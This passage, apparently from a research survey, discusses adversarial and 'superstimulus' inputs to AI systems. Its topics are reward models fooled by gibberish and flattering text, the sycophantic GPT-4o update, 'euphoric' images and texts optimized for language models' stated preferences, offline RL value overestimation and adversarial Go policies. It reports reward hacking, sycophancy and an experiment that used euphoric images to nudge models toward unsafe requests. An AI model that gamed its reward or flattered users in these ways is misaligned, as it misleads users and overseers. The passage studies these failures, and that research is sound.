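The lowest scores differed more between models. The Gemma model gave them to words for rape and murder, "Hitler" and slurs, while the Llama model gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues see signs of harmlessness training in the first list and helpfulness training in the second. Words for minority groups also ranked very low, and "homosexuals" was second from last in the Llama model. The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of the training data, which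 would mean the models learned to penalize the words for the answers they appeared in.

The highest-scoring tokens in these two models are reasonable answers to the question, so a complete search does not have to produce a bizarre result. There may be slight exaggeration, since both models scored "LOVE" above "love", but the Llama model scored "freedom" above "Freedom".

When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words generally scored higher, as they should. But a few tokens, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well as both the best thing and the worst. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and in many of the models they did so even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was. Both patterns show that the scores reflect more than how well a word answers the question.

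Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with one from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which averaged 0.29 between a model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the volunteers put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models ranked the volunteers' first choice, "Universe", 320th on average.

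The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not receive. This may explain part of the disagreement between the models and people, but it cannot explain the disagreement among the models.

There are too many longer answers to score one by one, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to propose replacement tokens, as in the text searches that maximize a unit's activation. For the small Gemma model, a three-token answer scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. The highest-scoring answers often combined words such as "love" and "life" with stray formatting marks or emoji, and many were ungrammatical. The researchers call these answers "superstimuli", by analogy with maximally activating images.

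### Searching for bad answers with high scores

A high score does not prove that an answer is bad, so a search for errors needs a second opinion. Bukharin and colleagues used another reward model. They trained an attacking policy to maximize

R₁ − kR₂

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and k is a constant, usually greater than 1. They also required R₁ to exceed the average score of ordinary answers. The search therefore favoured answers that the first model scored highly and the second scored very low.

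The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare 50 pairs of answers for each method. The judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was the worse one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. When language models did the judging, the figures ranged from 24% to 99%, and the researchers warn that these judges may be fooled as well. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

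These answers rarely worked on other reward models, whereas adversarial images often transfer between networks. Part of this difference comes from the search method, which subtracts the second model's score and therefore selects answers that do not transfer to that model.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the requirement that the text be readable. Their search used only the reward models' scores and produced meaningless strings. They tested eight strings for each of 100 prompts on two reward models, one of which had ranked first on a newer version of RewardBench. Depending on the model and the version of the attack, 93% to 100% of the strings outscored an answer to the same prompt by GPT-5, a far more capable language model. At most 1% of random strings did, so these reward models do not score all nonsense highly.

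For the top-ranked model, the GPT-5 answers averaged about 21 points more than random strings, and the optimized strings averaged 16 or 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers, depending on the version. In one version, the first seven-eighths of the string scored about 7, below the GPT-5 average of 17.5, but the whole string scored above 30. Small contributions that add up, as in the linear account of adversarial images, would not produce such a jump.

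### Exaggeration and nonsense

Some exploits are readable text that exaggerates traits people often reward, such as length, a confident tone or flattery. These resemble the gull's red rod. Other exploits are meaningless strings, which are closer to fooling images because people cannot see why they score highly.

The best-known case involving readable text is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its later explanation that the update had added a reward signal based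 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting the flattery.

A thumbs-up is often a sign of a good answer, but a supportive answer may earn one more easily than a critical one. Training on such ratings can therefore strengthen the supportive tone beyond the point where it helps the user. The ratings are only a probable cause, however. In an explanation that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made its model too supportive.

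A reward model that overrates a long or flattering answer may represent the answer's length and tone correctly but weight them too heavily. The fault would then lie in v, the evaluation, and the superstimulus reading would fit. The misperception reading seems more natural for meaningless strings, since they have no visible merit to overrate. But these studies measured only scores, which cannot show which reading is correct. Researchers could examine the reward model's internal activity to see whether it still distinguishes the string from a real answer. If it does, the model has represented the string as nonsense and still given it a high score.

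Neither kind of exploit passes the seeking test in the ordinary way, because the reward model does not act and the policy can learn to flatter without representing the score. In other cases, the evaluator and the actor are the same system, such as when an agent exploits its own value estimates or a language model is shown inputs optimized against its own choices.

### Which kind a search finds

Policies trained against a reward model tend to develop readable exploits. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Many of its answers were still good, with small quirks such as excessive formatting. With a gold model as the judge, 7.6% of the policy's answers counted as successful attacks, compared with 100% of those from the dedicated search. When people judged attacks on the three leading reward models, the over-trained policy succeeded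 18% to 24% of the time.

The KL divergence helps explain why meaningless text is rare. Suppose a policy always gives the same meaningless answer of 100 tokens, and the original model would have chosen each token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence is 100 × log 10,000, or about 921, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 ordinary answers produces a divergence of about 10. Best-of-n sampling will practically never find the meaningless answer, because the original model would have to write it first. Reinforcement learning can move further from the original model, but a KL penalty greatly reduces the reward for such an answer. The penalty for adding a compliment or another paragraph is much smaller, because the original model already does so now and then.

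An experimenter can remove these limits. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and designed their search to move outside natural language. But direct searches do not always produce nonsense. Bukharin and colleagues started theirs from an ordinary language model, and many of its answers were legible despite obvious faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a 2026 paper on scoring answers against a list of criteria, reports a search for ways to earn undeserved credit.

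The rubric paper names three patterns, all in readable text: talking around the question in an authoritative tone, bluffing about whether two formulas are equivalent, and reasoning plausibly towards a wrong choice.

The results of a search therefore depend more on the limits set for it than on who runs it. The KL penalty constrains a policy much as the regularizer constrains images in feature visualization, and both can hide weaknesses that remain in the network.

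### Whether retraining removes them

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The process took three times as much computation as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

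A reward model may still have weaknesses after one search for attacks fails. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, retrained reward models and search-engine models against several kinds of attack. Training against one kind often did not protect against others. Combining several kinds of training worked better, and policies trained with the resulting reward models exploited those models less. They also found that a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is, so they allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each.

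Zhang and colleagues propose retraining the reward model on their meaningless strings but leave this to future work. The retrained model might only learn to recognize the style of the attack, as Nguyen's image classifier partly did.

Readable exaggerations are harder to remove this way. A meaningless string is always a bad answer, so researchers can mark it as rejected without asking anyone. But length, confidence and support are often good, so someone has to judge case by case how much is too much for the reward model to learn the limit. The retraining by Bukharin and colleagues did help, since policies trained with their new reward models showed little tendency to write ever longer answers. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

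Retraining also depends on the people who compare the answers. If they prefer flattering answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score those answers higher, and more comparisons of the same kind will only train it to match that preference more closely.

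## Images and text optimized for a language model's stated preferences

Researchers can ask a chatbot what it prefers and compare its answers with what it chooses, whereas a reward model only scores what another model writes. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues used input optimization to find the text and images that language models say they prefer most. They call these inputs euphorics, and they call inputs that a model likes as little as possible dysphorics.

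The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says these models are "not necessarily conscious" but behave as though some things are good for them and others bad, which the study calls functional wellbeing. A comparison with supernormal stimuli doesn't require consciousness either. It depends on whether the misperception reading or the superstimulus reading fits, and the evidence on this differs between images and text.

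### From forced choices to a scale

Ren's team measured preferences in 56 models, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026), a philosopher's assessment of the team's study and two others. The team gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model could answer only A or B. The team also used images and audio clips.

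To turn the choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each experience an average value μ, called its utility, and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If A has a utility of 1, B has a utility of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the fraction is 1.41 and the model should choose A 92% of the time. If both spreads are 1.5, the figure drops to 68%. A program adjusts the utilities and spreads until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

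Pairwise choices, like a reward model's scores, give only the differences between experiences, so Ren's team used another technique to find the zero point between good and bad ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Center for AI Safety reports scores of +2.30 for a user's happy personal news, +0.70 for help with programming and −0.33 for tedious tasks. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63, lower than conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34.

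Forced choices give little information about the top of such a scale. With spreads of 0.5, an item wins more than 99.99% of the time whether it is 3 or 5 units above its rival. A euphoric's rank is therefore more reliable than its exact utility.

The answers are at least not arbitrary. Williams reports that the fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of the choices. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, predicted 82.9% using activity from before the model was asked to compare anything. Ren's team also asked models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy each experience had made them. The average correlation between these ratings and the utilities was 0.47 across 42 models, and it was higher for more capable models.

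In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) also found that models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behaviour, measured by how they moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they picked. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether either stated preferences or behaviour measures welfare.

### Three kinds of euphoric

Ren's team used reinforcement learning to make text euphorics. A small policy model writes a candidate text, the target model chooses between it and a few reference items, and the policy is rewarded when the target chooses the candidate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes the dysphoric version of the method, adds that the search keeps its strongest candidates and mixes them into the reference items, so that later candidates must beat earlier ones. The experimenter needs only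 the target's answers, not access to its weights.

The resulting text is readable. One example published by the Center for AI Safety, made for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, lists eight comforts, including sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, followed by thirteen words and short phrases such as "safe, loved, happy, content, at peace". A dysphoric made for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B describes a mind trapped in an endless loop of contradictory prompts and forced to cause harm. It describes this existence as "infinitely worse than nonexistence" and includes a plea for the reader to stop.

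Each image is 256 pixels square and consists of 196,608 numbers. A model that accepts images assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a program can follow the gradient to change these numbers and make the model more likely to choose the image. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed summary of the paper, the search began with random noise and ran for 500 steps.

The third kind is the soft prompt. A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt replaces those lists with numbers that the program adjusts directly. These numbers need not correspond to any words. The correct-perception test is hard to apply to a soft prompt because it doesn't depict or describe anything that the model could get right or wrong.

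### Static that outranks a cure for cancer

The optimized images scored well above the range of natural images. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that, for the image-reading version of Qwen 2.5 72B, the image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75 of optimization and levelled off near 4.5. The finished images still look like coloured static to people.

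Ren's team also had models rank 30 images together with 644 short texts. Each euphoric image ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Dysphoric images ranked below 99% of the texts, including a text in which an asteroid destroys Earth.

The search optimized only for the forced choice, but other measures rose too. The models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the sentiment of their open-ended replies rose by 0.48 on the researchers' scale. On a fixed set of conversations, the share that counted as positive experiences rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. The models showed no meaningful loss of ability on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and programming, so the images had not simply disrupted their general functioning.

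Dysphoric images had the opposite effect on mood. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that one model shown such an image answered a question about the future with the single word "grim".

The Center for AI Safety takes the fact that the measures move together as evidence that they reflect one underlying construct. That inference is reasonable, but the construct need not be wellbeing. If a model misidentifies the static as a picture of kittens, that one error will probably lead it to choose the picture, write cheerfully about it and give a high happiness rating. Real photographs of kittens would be a useful comparison. If they raised the ratings and brightened the tone just as much, the extra preference for the static would need a separate explanation.

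A change in a model's tone is also a poor guide to the internal state behind it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a direction associated with pain to a model's internal activity while the model completed neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". As they increased the strength, words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in 3, then 9, then 10 of 10 completions. None of the experiment's 160 completions contained words for physical pain. A sentiment score would have detected the negative tone without showing that the added direction was related to pain.

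### Four options that looked alike

Ren's team also let models act on their preferences. A model saw four options that gave no hint of what they led to. One led to a pool of euphoric images, one to good natural images, one to poor natural images and one to dysphoric images. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds and then chose freely.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that, over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric pool 61% of the time, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82% and Qwen 3 VL 32B 78%. Random choice would lead to that pool 25% of the time. All three models are made by Alibaba and accept images.

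A language model may repeat an earlier choice because that choice is in its context. If each of the three models had settled on an option at random, the chance of all three settling on the euphoric one would have been 1 in 64. Repetition alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the researchers varied which option led to which pool. The alternatives also included good natural images, so the models were doing more than avoiding unpleasant ones.

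The result passes the seeking test. In this respect the models resemble a monkey pressing a lever for a picture that excites its neurons, except that the models gave up nothing for their choice. Gioino's article calls this "human-like levels of addiction", which is too strong, because addiction involves continuing despite negative consequences. A better test would make the model choose between the euphoric option and either finishing a task or getting a reward it otherwise values.

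A second experiment set models' image preferences against their safety training. The researchers asked models to carry out unsafe requests, using euphoric images as a promised reward, dysphoric images as a threat and neutral images as a control. Compliance was highest with the euphoric images and lowest with the dysphoric ones, but the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases less than 5. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the paper suggests that safety training still takes priority over such preferences in current models. The small effect also fits a simpler explanation, that these preferences are weak when anything else is at stake.

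Seeking cannot settle whether the models perceive the images correctly, because a model that mistakes static for kittens will seek it too.

### What the models report seeing

When Ren's team asked models to describe the euphoric images, the answers included kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces. One image was described as a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and another as a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. The descriptions of dysphoric images on the Center for AI Safety's page include distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

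These reports support the misperception reading, in which the model's representation, p, encodes static as kittens and its evaluation, v, responds as it would to kittens. On this reading, the image exploits the same weakness as an adversarial example, but it changes the model's preference instead of its label.

However, the descriptions are not independent of the preference. An image that makes cheerful answers more likely might also lead a model to name cheerful things such as kittens, whether or not the model represents any. The details count against this to some extent, since a general push towards cheerfulness would not by itself explain why a model describes a Buddha as blue. Researchers could check by asking, in separate conversations, where each animal is in the image, how many there are and what they are doing. If the answers agreed, the model would probably be representing a definite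 scene.

Misperception also doesn't fully explain why the static scored higher than every natural image in the comparison. If the model merely mistook the static for a photograph of kittens, the static should score about as high as such a photograph. The image may activate the model's features for kittens, babies and smiles more strongly than any photograph could, or activate more of them at once. In that case p is wrong and v keeps rising with these activations well past the natural range, so both readings would be partly right.

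Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer between models, but *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that an image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another. The paper attributes this to euphorics exploiting judgements peculiar to each model. This weakens the case that the static exaggerates something that training rewarded. Patterns that predict kittens in photographs should be useful to many networks trained on photographs, so an image built from them should have some effect on other models. Because the images don't transfer, they look more like Nakkiran's adversarial bugs, which depended on one set of weights.

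But the failure could have other causes. Models differ in how they resize and divide an image before processing it, and 500 steps of optimization against a single model leave ample room to exploit that model's details. Optimizing one image against several models at once would be more informative. If the resulting images worked on new models, and especially if people could see smiles or fur in them, they would seem much closer to passing the exaggeration test.

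A dieter who buys a sucralose drink knows what is in it. To test whether the model's preference for the images would also survive accurate information, researchers could tell the model that the picture is static that a program has optimized to attract it, confirm that the model can use this fact in other answers, and then repeat the choices. If the preference survived, it would no longer depend on a false belief about kittens. It could still depend on a false signal earlier in the network, just as the dieter's preference depends on a false signal from the tongue.

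### A pleasant afternoon or a saved life

The text euphorics are harder to explain as misperception. They describe sunlight, bread and friends, and any recent language model can accurately say so. Yet according to the Center for AI Safety, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life "in contrived settings". The Center's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* reports that models preferred such texts to curing cancer and judged dysphorics to be worse than large-scale nuclear war. It calls these preferences alien.

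Optimized text meets the exaggeration test better than images that look like static. Each item in the list is something that human writing associates with happiness, and the optimized text contains far more of them than a natural sentence would. It resembles the strings of "love" and "life" that Christian and colleagues found when they searched for answers that reward models score highly. It isn't known whether training rewarded a model for preferring such scenes, but developers reward warm and agreeable replies, and a model learns from human text that people in such scenes say they are happy.

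But the question may account for much of the result. If asked which made them happier, an afternoon with close friends or the news that a stranger's life had been saved, many people would truthfully choose the afternoon, even though they would give it up to save the stranger. A question about happiness compares feelings, so reading the answer as a ranking of outcomes would lead to the false conclusion that these people value the afternoon more than the stranger's life.

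The exact wording therefore matters, and published accounts of it vary. For past experiences, Williams quotes a question about which one made the model "more happy / less sad". Ren told Gioino that the search optimized only "what do you prefer, A or B", and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* also uses the word "prefer". The Center calls the comparison for text "hypothetical". Even "prefer" is ambiguous, because it can mean which experience a model would rather have or which event it would rather bring about.

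The texts being compared also differ in form. "A life is saved" describes an event and leaves the reader to infer the feelings, while the euphoric text names them outright. A reader looking for the happier option will find the word "happy" only in the euphoric text. The dysphoric text goes further and includes the claim that it is infinitely worse than not existing. A model that accepts this claim must rank the text as a worse experience than nuclear war, because a plain description of a war doesn't state how bad it feels to anyone.

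Four variations would help to separate these explanations:

- Ask which event the model would bring about, with the same two texts.
- Describe the comfort as an event, such as "a stranger spends a pleasant afternoon with friends".
- Describe the rescue as a feeling, with the relief, gratitude and joy of the rescuer spelled out.
- Give the model real control over something, so that choosing the comfort has a consequence that it can observe.

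If the preference for comfort disappeared in the first three, the original result would mainly reflect how the question was phrased. If the model still chose the comfort when its choice determined whether someone was rescued, that would be strong evidence for a preference that no developer intended.

The format explanation doesn't fully rule out the superstimulus reading. Words that name feelings normally accompany good experiences, and a model that values an experience by counting those words has learned to respond to the words instead of the good experience they indicate. A text that repeats such words thirteen times would then be a supernormal stimulus for the way the model answers questions about happiness. This would not mean that the model wants comfort more than it wants people to live.

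The text could also exploit a model's mistaken representation of itself. The euphoric mentions bare feet on grass and a cup of tea in one hand, but a language model has neither feet nor hands. The model may represent the scene correctly but mistake itself for the human narrator, and answer as the narrator would.

Whether a model would seek out euphoric text is still an open question. The four-option experiment offered pools of images, and choosing between two descriptions in a hypothetical question is different from working to receive one of them. It is also unclear whether seeking would mean trying to read the text again or trying to bring about what it describes, such as warm afternoons for people.

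### Feeling, preference or role

Ren's team describe what they measure in terms of pleasure and pain, but Williams disputes that their methods can identify either. He asks whether the internal states found in their study and two related ones play the role of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state, and leaves aside whether those states are conscious. He wrote his paper partly on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

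Williams grants that the studies found internal states that vary systematically from positive to negative. In his view, this is not enough to distinguish valence from several related things. A model could have a preference, a goal that it pursues without any state that works like pleasure. It could hold a value judgement, such as the belief that one experience is better than another. It could be mistakenly attributing a feeling to someone, possibly itself. Or it could be playing a character who has feelings.

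The question itself may encourage the last of these. Asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, and Williams suggests that this might prompt it to play a subject with feelings. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, likewise told Gioino that it is unclear whether the system in the study is expressing feelings or "representing what a helpful assistant would feel in this situation".

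The study's main behavioural evidence comes from giving models a function that ended the conversation, which they tended to use more in conversations with low utility. Williams notes that this correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might end such conversations and report that they made it sad without being in any unpleasant state. Ren's team also did not test whether altering the internal activity their probe had picked out would by itself make a model end a conversation.

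Williams adds that the study did not test any action by which a model could get more of something it liked, or any preferences across text, images and audio. Published accounts of the euphorics, which he does not discuss, describe both kinds of test. In the four-option experiment, models could return to the images they liked, and the joint ranking mixed images with text. These results fill part of the gap, but they don't show whether a model was trying to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller, or was only choosing between pictures.

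Some of Williams's alternative explanations are compatible with treating euphorics as superstimuli. A rod can be a superstimulus for a gull chick without giving it pleasure, and a euphoric only needs to be what a model's learned preferences favour most. If Ren's team measured a preference and called it pleasure, their results would still count as evidence of a superstimulus. Williams describes a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues that gives some support to the preference interpretation. They found an internal direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task, and pushing the model's activity along it changed which task the model chose. The effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

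A more serious objection is that the model may be making a value judgement or an attribution. A model that says the comfortable afternoon contains more happiness may be correctly comparing the two descriptions without wanting either one itself. This objection still applies to text, but the choices among unmarked options count against it for images, because the models repeatedly acted to see the euphoric ones.

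Role-play is the hardest case to classify. If the preference belongs to a friendly assistant character, another character should have different preferences, and Gilg's team did find that the preferences they measured changed with the character. Ren's team could test this for euphorics by searching for them while the same model plays a pirate, a judge and an accountant. If each character had different euphorics, the search would be finding what the character is supposed to like. Those preferences would still affect what the model does while it plays that character.

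Ren acknowledges in Gioino's article that training may simply have taught models to sound distressed or grateful at the right times. But he says models also show traits that, to his knowledge, no laboratory trains for, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. This is weak evidence against the training explanation, since models can pick up that preference from human writing without anyone training for it.

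### Follow-ups and the caution about dysphorics

The nearest thing to a replication is *The Poison Is the Medicine*, a self-published blog post. The post describes two small text generators that were rewarded for how their text moved a model's internal activity along five chosen axes, rather than for matching stated preferences. The euphoric generator settled on quiet scenes of belonging to an institution, with lines about starting the new year with an opportunity. The dysphoric generator produced bureaucratic restrictions. After reading the dysphoric samples, eight models from four companies rated their own wellbeing at 1 out of 7.

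So text can affect models it was not optimized for, which the static could not do. This is expected if the text works through its meaning, since all these models understand English. It is only modest evidence about preferences, because a model that has just read a bleak passage may give a bleak rating to stay consistent with it. One search found warm bread and the other found a job offer, though the two might have converged if models shared one most-preferred kind of text. The choice of score and target model evidently affects the result, as the regularizer does for optimized images.

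Ren's team present euphorics as a practical way to improve functional wellbeing. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* sets two conditions for any such intervention: it should shift several measures of welfare together, and it should not damage the model's ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. Euphoric images appear to meet the first condition, but it is more doubtful that they meet the second. An image that turns most of a model's negative experiences into positive ones may make a failed task look like a success to the model. Unchanged test scores don't exclude this, because a model can solve as many problems as before and be worse at noticing which ones it got wrong.

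In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety warns that "blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that are desirable to humans". The warning holds under either reading. If the images work because the model misperceives them, showing it more of them satisfies a preference for kittens that the images don't contain. If the text reveals a real preference for the comfort it describes, satisfying that preference may conflict with what people want the model to do.

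The researchers are more cautious about dysphorics. They made some because a valid measure should move in both directions. But the Center for AI Safety says such work should not be scaled up by default, and the paper advises against it without strong support from the research community. Ren told Gioino that he is cautious because the models might be conscious, in which case creating images that seem to induce misery would be quite wrong. The Posthumanist, in *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, argues that the word "functional" lets researchers avoid admitting that they have found pleasure and pain. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, for the reasons Williams gives.

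The method is easy to invert, because changing the sign of the score makes the search reward the least preferred text instead of the most preferred. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* tests AI systems that write code by asking them to build this dysphoric search and checking which protections they add without being told to, such as a limit that stops the search early, a step that shows the subject model something it prefers, or a request for its consent.

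## Agents that act on their own learned value estimates

In most of the cases so far, a researcher or a training program searched for the extreme input. Many artificial agents do such a search themselves, by estimating how good each available action would be and taking the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates contain errors, this way of choosing favours actions that the agent overrates.

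### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Suppose an agent compares several options that are in fact equally good, and each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error of typical size σ. The errors average zero over all the options, but not for the option with the highest estimate:

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8σ |
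| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1 million | 4.9σ |

This is known as the optimizer's curse. It is harmless here because every option is equally good, but it becomes harmful when the errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose ten familiar actions are worth 1 each, with typical errors of 0.1, and 1,000 unfamiliar actions are worth 0, with typical errors of 1. The best familiar action will look worth about 1.15 and the best unfamiliar one about 3.2. The agent will almost always choose an unfamiliar action and get nothing.

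### Learning from a fixed set of records

In reinforcement learning, many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. They repeatedly move this estimate towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is a search over the agent's own estimates, so each update passes an overestimate back to the previous state. If every true value is zero, each state offers ten actions and each estimate carries a fresh error of size σ, the overestimates build up to an average of 1.54σ × γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, that is about 152σ.

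An agent that can try an action it overrates gets a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate. But developers sometimes want an agent to learn only from existing records, for instance because trial and error with a real robot would be slow or dangerous. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how badly agents trained this way can perform.

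Three experiments used a simulated hopping robot and a standard learning algorithm to train an agent on recorded data. In the first, the records came from a million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random variation in its actions. In the second, they came from an expert agent. In the third, two agents with the same algorithm learned at the same time from identical records, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the records. In all three experiments, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and in the third it did worse in every trial. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit.

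The agent trained on a million examples of an expert's good behaviour, but it soon stopped behaving that way. It had learned to overrate actions that the expert never took, and the examples contained nothing to correct those estimates. Enquist and Arak's networks also overrated the 20 cm tail, which was missing from their training data, but they did not then choose it.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy that limits the search. A generative network learns which actions are typical of the data and proposes a few, the program adjusts them slightly, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. In every test, this agent matched or beat the one that had collected the data, but when the data came from an expert, simply imitating the expert worked best.

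### Penalizing unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the estimates instead. During training, their program minimizes

α × (average Q of the actions the agent favours − average Q of the actions in the records) + the usual prediction error

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For actions in the records, the prediction error keeps the estimate close to the observed rewards. Unfamiliar actions have no such anchor, so the penalty pushes their values down.

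The hopping robot's scores show the effect, on a scale where an expert gets about 100:

| Source of the records | Standard agent | Imitation | Conservative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Partly trained agent | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Random actions and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

The standard agent did worse with expert records than with random ones, as it did on the two other simulated robots in the study. This is probably because random records show the poor results of many bad actions, whereas expert records contain few bad actions from which an agent could learn what to avoid. The conservative agent's advantage over imitation was greatest with mixed records, where imitation meant copying the random actions too.

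Kumar and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with the rewards they obtained. A common precaution is to train several value networks and use their lowest estimate. With records from the partly trained agent, the lowest of two estimates was too high by 26 trillion on average, and the lowest of twenty was still too high by 885,000. The conservative agent's estimate was too low by 7.5.

One network computes all the value estimates, so changing one changes others. This can push estimates into the trillions, which repeated selection of ordinary errors cannot explain. Suppose that raising the estimate for a recorded action by 1 also raises the estimate for an unfamiliar action in the next state by 1.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates then multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089. After 200 rounds, the error is about 25 million times as large.

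Pessimism can make an agent reject an unfamiliar action that is really better. Levine, Kumar and colleagues warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that such a penalty tends to make the estimates far too low. The term that raises the value of recorded actions reduces this problem. In the example above, the estimate was too low by 7.5 with that term and by 157 without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as an influential way to address the overrating of unfamiliar actions.

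These agents pass the range test, since no real action could earn a reward in the trillions. But a Q-value is a prediction of reward, and the agent chooses the action because it overestimates that reward. When an agent can try the action and observe the result, the estimate falls and the agent stops preferring the action, which fits the misperception reading.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

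Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They use it to compare many possible plans and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. Such a model can be accurate for nearly every plan and still mislead the planner. Suppose that for one plan in a thousand, the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, and this makes the plan look better than any real route. A robot that picked plans at random would rarely run into this error, but one that compares 10,000 plans will come across about ten faulty ones and nearly always choose one of them.

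Small errors also accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step prediction has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Fujimoto and colleagues describe compounding errors as a well-known problem, and note that some designers steer the agent towards situations where the model is more certain. This depends on knowing where the model is uncertain. Designers often train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, but a whole group can be far too optimistic at once, as Kumar's twenty value networks were.

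A planner can limit the damage by taking one step, looking at the result and planning again. A robot that reaches the wall will detect that it is solid. This does not help if the first step is irreversible.

### A Go program that walked into lost positions

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, it uses this network to explore possible continuations. This exploration is measured in visits, and a few dozen per move are enough for superhuman play.

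Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

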